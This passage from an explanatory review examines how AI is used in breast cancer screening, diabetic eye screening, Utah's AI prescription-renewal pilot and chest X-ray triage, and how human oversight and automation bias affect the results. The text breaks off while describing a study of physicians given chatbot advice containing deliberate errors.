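The results also varied with the type of scan. Ordinary two-dimensional mammograms were used for 17,333 women, and tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and builds them into a stack of thin slices, was used for 13,968. With two-dimensional images, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled an additional 1.3% of women. With tomosynthesis, both rates hardly changed, but 9 of the 11 cancers in scans the software cleared were in tomosynthesis scans. Judging from the workload figures, the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis scans, so it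 missed a known cancer in about one in 1,000, compared with about one in 5,400 for two-dimensional images. This comparison rests on only 11 cancers, and radiologists may see more on tomosynthesis, which would reveal more of the software's misses.

Neither strategy seems to have used an arbitrator to reduce false alarms. The registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* describes the standard readings as independent and "non-consensual". An arbitrator might have dismissed many of the extra recalls, but might also have dismissed some of the extra cancers.

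### AI as the second reader, with human arbitration

Warren and colleagues tested how arbitrators respond when an AI flags a mammogram. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, 45,602 of whom remained after exclusions, to compare two arrangements. The human arm used the decisions of the two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decisions and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. They saw the AI's marks, and their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

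The researchers knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months, so they could count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening three years later, and check whether the AI would have caught them earlier.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
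| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, but only 12 remained flagged afterwards. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, which established that the AI arm was non-inferior. Both figures are low because they include cancers that nobody found until years later. Warren and colleagues conclude, however, that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection once people had arbitrated.

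The 32.4% figure overstates how many visible cancers the arbitrators dismissed. Before arbitration, the AI arm also flagged 11.8% of women who did not develop cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 16 of the 136 women with later interval cancers by chance, so some of its 44 flags may have had nothing to do with a visible cancer.

Judging from the percentages, the arbitrators also removed about 3,860 false alarms in the AI arm but missed 117 cancers in doing so, or one cancer for every 33 false alarms removed. In the worked example of readers in series, one cancer was missed for every 52 false alarms removed. Whether the trade-off in the AI arm is worthwhile depends on how much a woman loses when her diagnosis comes up to three years later, which the study did not measure.

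### The 93 cancers the arbitrators overruled

The arbitrators decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had recalled. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's marks with the location of the cancer, which experts had recorded for 84 of the women.

In 36 of the 84 cases, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who found healthy tissue there had good reason to dismiss the mark, even though the woman had cancer. A recall might have led doctors to the cancer by accident, but it might also have shown that the marked spot was normal and given false reassurance about the rest of the breast. Counting these cases as correct AI decisions makes the AI look more useful to an arbitrator than it was. When the researchers required the mark to be on the cancer,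 the AI's own sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 27% to 16%.

Other studies have found similar problems. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI on 115,973 women. It flagged 25% of interval cancers, but marked the precise spot in only 58% of those. A smaller US study of a different patient group, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), looked at 10 interval cancers in scans that an AI had scored as intermediate or elevated risk. The AI had marked the cancer in 3 cases and another part of the breast in 7.

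That leaves 48 overruled cancers for which the AI did mark a cancer. In 24 cases, it marked only the cancer. In 20, it also marked other areas, and in the other 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI found one but missed another. Extra marks may have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 wrong marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could examine but the AI did not analyse, probably also influenced the decisions. Arbitrators had earlier images for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, though it is sometimes a slow-growing cancer, so an arbitrator who sees no change has a sensible reason to overrule an AI that cannot make the comparison. The AI also gave arbitrators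 little information to weigh, because it marked areas of the image with boxes without showing how suspicious each one was.

The same arbitrators correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer. They let the other 817 false alarms stand, so they weren't ignoring it. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options.

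Moving people from second reading to arbitration leaves them with fewer readings but more arbitrations. The AI halved the number of first and second readings on the scans it could process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

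Those savings depend on how readily the AI flags a scan. Kelly and colleagues ran it in the background at two working services in 2023, with a threshold based on older images. At first it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%, so the researchers had to make it less sensitive. They also calculated that using the AI as second reader would increase detection by at least 17.7%, but this was before arbitration. Warren and colleagues show how much of such a gain can disappear when real arbitrators review the cases.

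### Extra alerts after a person has cleared the scan

An AI can also act as a safety net that alerts radiologists only after they have found nothing. PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could open each scan in ordinary software or in an AI-supported viewer made by Vara. The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist was about to clear a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

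Radiologists received 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. An accepted alert sent the case to the consensus conference rather than directly to recall. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. The second reader might have noticed some of these cancers anyway, so the alerts may have added fewer than 204 diagnoses.

In GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland, arbitrators accepted far fewer of the AI's recall recommendations. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept the AI's results hidden until double reading and any arbitration had finished. The AI recommended recalling 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Two or three arbitrators reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, or 4.1%, of whom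 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by 10.4%. It also increased recalls by 11.3%.

In a third study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used Transpara as an extra reader alongside two radiologists in Germany. They sent every scan with a Transpara score of 10 to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious.

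| | Alerts on scans that readers had cleared | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues) | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 |
| GEMINI (de Vries and colleagues) | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 |
| Third reader (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |

GEMINI's alerts were more frequent than PRAIM's and came later in screening, so their low acceptance does not mean that Scottish readers were more stubborn. The AI in GEMINI raised an alert for 12.4% of all women, whereas radiologists in PRAIM saw one in 0.9% of examinations. PRAIM's alerts came after one person had cleared the scan, while GEMINI's came after the whole routine process, when most of the visible cancers had already been found. Even so, 4 of the 11 cancers in GEMINI were in women whom arbitrators had decided not to recall until they looked again with the AI's mark in front of them.

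Reviewers in GEMINI most often rejected an alert because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram (53.6% of rejections) or because it looked benign (30.2%). They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the alerts and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 31% when they took two to five minutes. This pattern is consistent with most false alarms being easy to recognise, but also with reviewers dismissing some cancers too quickly. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up that would show how many of the 1,290 rejected alerts were correct.

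PRAIM has a different weakness, which is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. They used it more often on scans it had tagged as normal, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. After that correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same.

### What the human veto does at each point

These programmes used different AIs, thresholds and screening intervals, so we cannot tell from their detection rates which arrangement is best. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, most of them simulations, triage cut recalls by 11% without lowering detection. In AITIC, which also used triage, recalls rose. We can still use the studies to compare two kinds of veto, overruling an AI's alarm and overruling its all-clear.

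Letting reviewers veto the AI's alarms protects women from unnecessary recalls, but it limits how far the AI can improve on the reviewers' own judgement. If the AI marks a cancer that the arbitrators cannot recognise, they will probably reject it. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitration therefore brought two quite different sets of initial decisions to almost the same result. MASAI gave radiologists less freedom on the riskiest scans by requiring a recall unless they identified an obvious false alarm. That rule may have helped MASAI's detection rate, but the trial did not test it separately.

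Letting radiologists overrule the AI's all-clears catches fewer cancers than having them review its safety-net alerts, and it leads to more recalls for each cancer found. Radiologists in PRAIM recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, about one in 95, had cancer. More than one in three of the women they recalled after accepting a safety-net alert had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%.

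The few cancers found only because of this veto can be dangerous. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI had scored too low to send to the conference. Four of these had scores of 7 or less, so under the AITIC rule no radiologist would have seen them. Three of the four were triple-negative, an often aggressive type of breast cancer that does not respond to hormone treatment. By contrast, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. A programme that lets software clear scans could therefore find more cancers overall but still miss some that most needed early treatment.

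Some researchers have considered removing both vetoes and leaving only the uncertain cases to people. Warren and colleagues suggest that scans on which the AI is very confident of cancer could go straight to recall, without arbitration. A Danish simulation on 114,421 past screenings, included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, combined this with automatic clearing, so that two radiologists read only the middle group. Detection almost stayed the same, moving from 6.9 to 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 2.5% to 2.1%. But verification bias affects such simulations, because the extra women an AI would recall had no further tests at the time.

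## Systems that decide without an expert

When software clears a scan by itself, as it did in AITIC, it applies a score threshold for raising an alarm that the developer and the regulator set in advance for every patient. In setting it, they weighed the risk of missing an illness against the risk of a false alarm, and nobody weighs those risks again for the individual patient.

### A threshold set in advance

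Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a probability p of being ill, and that a miss does R times as much harm as a false alarm. Clearing the patient carries an expected harm of pR, and referring the patient carries an expected harm of 1 − p. The doctor should refer when pR is larger than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1/(1 + R)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the doctor should refer anyone with more than a 5% chance of being ill. Few doctors calculate this threshold, but they do adjust to the patient. Someone who has skipped three appointments may not come back for years, so a miss would do that person more harm. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm for this patient, the threshold falls to 2%. Software with a fixed threshold of 5% would still clear the patient at a 3% risk of being ill.

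On the other hand, a regulator can test a fixed threshold before release, whereas doctors' personal thresholds vary and seldom appear in any record.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect it. The system was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

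Trained staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images. If the software cannot grade them, it gives no result. Otherwise it reports within minutes whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who makes the final diagnosis. No doctor at the clinic checks the negative results.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) describes the study behind the FDA's decision. Researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. They compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. They had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. It could grade the images of 96.1% of participants.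 The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic screened 1,000 similar people, about 39 would get no result. If the disease were equally common among the other 961, the software would refer 268 of them, 199 correctly, and clear 693. Of those cleared, 29, or one in 24, would have more than mild retinopathy that a specialist should see.

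*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a later Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% and specificity from 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard. The same answers could therefore meet or miss the original 85% target. EyeArt, a second FDA-approved system, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. Its developer seems to have accepted more false alarms to get fewer misses, although differences between the trials could also explain the figures.

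A system that misses more cases than a specialist can still find more disease if it screens more people. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* reported in 2018 that only half of patients with poorly controlled diabetes received the yearly screening they needed. If specialists caught every case in that half, and the disease was equally common in the other half, they would find 50% of all cases. Software with a sensitivity of 87.2% would find as many once it screened about 57% of patients. In a randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Patients benefit only if those who test positive then see a specialist.

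The maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have used IDx-DR and, unusually, accepts liability for it by contract.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can make a treatment decision. In January 2026 the state announced that software from Doctronic would renew existing prescriptions. Utah waived the rules that reserve this task for licensed clinicians, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

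The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, lets the software issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals for about 190 drugs. Most of these drugs treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also includes contraceptives, steroids and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

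A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a service that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent medical events and any lab tests due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The software must pass the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that when a reporter requested a normally eligible drug they had recently refilled, the software refused and transferred them to a video chat with a doctor.

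Physicians' involvement shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase One is therefore decision support. Seven months into the pilot, a physician was still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although Fortune (2026) had reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". The Fierce Healthcare article also describes Phase Two as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the agreement.

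In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations too cautious. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would not agree with about 65 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22 of those.

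The 97% figure is generous because approval from one of two reviewers was enough. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom the AI failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

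The pilot is also too small to rule out rare harm. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When no harm occurs in a group, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of patients. Even if 250 patients had no serious incident, that limit would be 1.2%, or one patient in 83.

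Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. Out of 1,000 requests, about 87 escalations were too cautious and 193 were appropriate. A looser threshold would spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but it might also approve some renewals that need a physician, and the change would apply to every later patient.

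In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They argued that every refill requires a new check of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair defence of Phase One, but it does not address the board's objection to the later phases.

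Officials accepted some of the clinical criticism. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drug list and requiring laboratory results and regular physician visits for patients on anticoagulants. Officials defended the list partly by saying that it excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memo they asked for laboratory tests with several drugs on the list.

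By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion's software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to hand the case over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

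### Normal chest X-rays

One proposal for chest X-rays is to let software report only the plainly normal images. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found that an AI could identify half of the normal X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. Because 29% of the X-rays were normal, letting the AI report the ones it identified would reduce radiologists' reporting workload by about 15%.

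How often a cleared X-ray hides something depends on where the clinic uses the software. Suppose the threshold lets the software clear half of all normal X-rays but also, by mistake, 1% of abnormal ones. A hospital with the same mix of patients as in that study would have 71% abnormal images. A screening service might have 5%, since *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of chest X-rays that show disease. For every 10,000 X-rays, the results would be:

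| | Hospital (71% abnormal) | Screening service (5% abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 1,450 | 4,750 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared | 71 | 5 |
| Cleared X-rays that are abnormal | 1 in 21 | 1 in 951 |

Sensitivity is 99% in both places, but a "normal" report is far more trustworthy at the screening service. Many of the hospital's 71 misses might be harmless findings, such as old scars, so a developer also needs to count the dangerous misses separately.

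Radiologists also miss abnormalities. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI compared 25,104 X-rays with radiologists' reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of these were clinically relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or about one in 700 X-rays. Of the 35, 25 were lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes cancer. The true rate is probably higher, because the study could not count findings that both the radiologist and the AI had missed. The measured rate cannot be compared directly with the figures in the table, which include trivial abnormalities.

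### Safeguards and their gaps

Each of these systems has a narrow task and leaves unsuitable cases to people. IDx-DR gives no result for a poor image, Doctronic's software escalates complicated requests, and chest X-ray software leaves anything that is not clearly normal to a radiologist. Refusing a case protects the patient only if someone then handles it. In the eye-screening example, about 9 of the 39 people without a result would have retinopathy.

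A later step can also catch errors, but often only the false alarms. The eye specialist sees the patients IDx-DR refers but not the ones it clears, so a missed case may not be found until the next screening. In prescription renewal, a miss means renewing a drug that a physician would have stopped or changed. Protection against misses is better here because a pharmacist sees every renewal, with a label showing that it came from an AI. However, the pharmacist may have little more to go on than the dispensing history the AI has already checked.

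Somebody has to monitor the system after release. Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals, complaints and agreement with physicians, and must report any harm it learns of.

### Arguments for and against autonomy

Supporters of autonomy can point to disagreement among experts. In Utah, the second physician approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. An image classifier with fixed settings always gives the same answer for the same image. Doctronic uses generative AI, which may give different answers to the same case, so its consistency needs testing.

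An automated rule is also easier to audit. Doctronic must log every decision point. The state's memo, by contrast, describes ordinary clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. The software may be no worse than that practice, even if it is worse than a careful appointment.

Faster prescription renewals could plausibly improve access to care in Utah, but this is unproven. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. It also cites an estimate linking 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines, but that figure covers every reason for not taking them, so it is a poor guide to how many lives faster renewals would save. The state's last status report found no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later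 phases.

The clearest argument against autonomy is that software may mishandle unusual patients. Doctronic's software can see which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled, but not necessarily the patient's health record. A patient on an antidepressant may have a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or someone on a blood pressure drug may have developed kidney disease, and they may not think to mention it. The memo acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. It still recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records rather than require it, because a requirement would exclude many people who lack a regular doctor.

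Performance can also drift if patients, equipment or the software itself change after a regulator has accepted a threshold. Kelly and colleagues had a similar problem in breast screening, where the threshold they first used no longer suited newer images. The chest X-ray study is somewhat reassuring because its results were similar to those from hospitals with different patients. The tasks given to AI can also expand. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of the drugs in Utah's pilot low risk but warns that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to much wider use.

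The hardest problem is that nobody may notice when the AI wrongly approves a renewal. A patient harmed by a renewal might go to an emergency department where the staff do not know that an AI approved it, and Doctronic can report only the harm it hears about. If the AI's early performance continued into Phase Three, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would end in a renewal that neither physician would have approved. A monthly check of 5–10% of renewals would probably find one or two of them. To find more, physicians would have to review more renewals, which would use up some of the time the software saves.

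## How over-reliance develops

Physicians who reviewed more of the AI's renewals in Utah would find nothing wrong with most of them, and people struggle to keep checking carefully when they rarely find errors. Over-reliance tends to develop gradually from there. After a run of correct outputs, an expert comes to trust the system and checks it less, because checking takes effort. The system's answer then begins to affect how the expert reads the evidence. If nobody notices the errors that follow, the expert has no reason to become more careful again. Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

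### Automation bias in the flight simulator

Psychologists described automation bias in aviation before anyone documented it in medicine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared errors on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half of them had the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

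*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. People with the aid did modestly better wherever it made no error. The comparison also showed that omission errors, in which people miss a problem the aid failed to flag, arose from having the aid. If people had been inattentive in general, they would have missed these problems without the aid too.

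Trained pilots make these errors as well. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" evidence that they would have expected to see but that was not there. A pilot who misremembers in this way is unlikely to learn from the mistake, because the decision seems well founded in hindsight.

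Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is too little monitoring of an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a pilot who is steering and talking to air traffic control looks less often at a gauge that the computer is already monitoring. On this account, people can over-rely on a computer without being lazy or believing it is infallible.

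Attention can also fail after a person has looked at the evidence. Someone who follows wrong advice may not have examined the evidence against it, may have examined it and explained it away, or may have looked straight at it without taking it in. If a hospital's records showed that a radiologist viewed an image for a minute, any of the three could still have happened.

### A run of correct answers

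A doctor who starts using an AI system doesn't know how often it will be wrong on local patients, and the first few cases are a poor guide. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting its first ten cases right (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Even a system that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of doing so.

In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

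| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall if 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the two rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, and only the very experienced group did better. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to accept a suggested category that was too high. In a clinic, such errors would mainly cause false alarms.

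These figures overstate the danger in ordinary practice. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the later images, far more often than systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out. The radiologists' mistakes had no consequences for patients. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than wrong suggestions with none, so part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists may come from the help that correct suggestions gave them. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the results cannot show how much that opening run contributed.

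Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tracked how trust changed from one case to the next. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians online and showed each participant 21 short fictional cases with AI recommendations. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale before learning whether the recommendation was correct. The first four recommendations were correct. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over those four, then dropped to 3.56 at the fifth, which was wrong. In the other set, it began at 4.80 and dropped to 3.54 at the fifth case. Participants evidently noticed something implausible about the wrong recommendation before learning that it was wrong.

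Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next, after accounting for whether the next one was correct. People may carry an impression of the AI from case to case, so that an early success makes a later error more acceptable. Choudhury and colleagues caution that the pattern could also arise because some people consistently give higher ratings than others.

### Why checking declines

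Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and a doctor can check an output in three minutes and always recognises an error. The doctor finds one error in every 50 checks on average, which takes two and a half hours. If a better version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, finding one error takes ten hours. Those ten hours may be worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but until the doctor finds it, every check turns up nothing while other patients wait.

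Skitka thought that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have, according to a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists in the mammography experiment spent less time on each image as the session went on. They may have been checking less, but they were also getting used to the software.

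Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Where they looked on the image changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in a clinic. But a screening programme that assumes its readers will find 71% of the cancers the AI misses could greatly overestimate how many they will find.

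Clinicians also follow wrong machine readings when treating patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. They accepted wrong readings much less often than participants in the mammography experiment did, but this study involved real patients.

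### The machine's answer as an anchor

An expert who does check may still start from the machine's answer and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure it by treating the expert's final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

A weight w of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its estimate completely.

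In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in pathology, where specialists examine tissue under a microscope. They asked 28 experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a working AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on the rest. In both rounds, they did half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

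In their final answers, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. Moving about halfway towards advice is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. However, these experts also moved towards poor advice, although they gave it less weight.

A modest shift can matter when treatment depends on a cut-off. Direct DNA sequencing of a tumour needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If an expert correctly estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and w is 0.44, the final estimate is about 29%. The laboratory would then run the test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and might miss a mutation that should have guided treatment, a false negative caused by anchoring on the AI's estimate.

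Experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them, they followed it to the other side of the 25% line, moving from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Those 38 cases, about 7% of the total, are the study's measure of automation bias. The AI still brought estimates closer to the truth on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

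The 7% rate understates how susceptible the experts were, because it includes images on which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since people often give different estimates when they see the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

These reversals were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each half of the experiment, but their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. The AI's weight in the final estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. With so few reversals, Rosbach and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency, and a countdown only imperfectly reproduces the pressure of a long queue of cases. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

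Human advice can also cause anchoring. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels. This is consistent with the earlier finding that omission errors arise from having an automated aid, because that finding concerned problems the computer failed to flag, whereas these physicians received an explicit wrong answer.

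### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can support a diagnosis with a fluent argument, which may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch errors in a chatbot's advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025 they randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either ordinary diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could use other reference material and could ignore the chatbot. About 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

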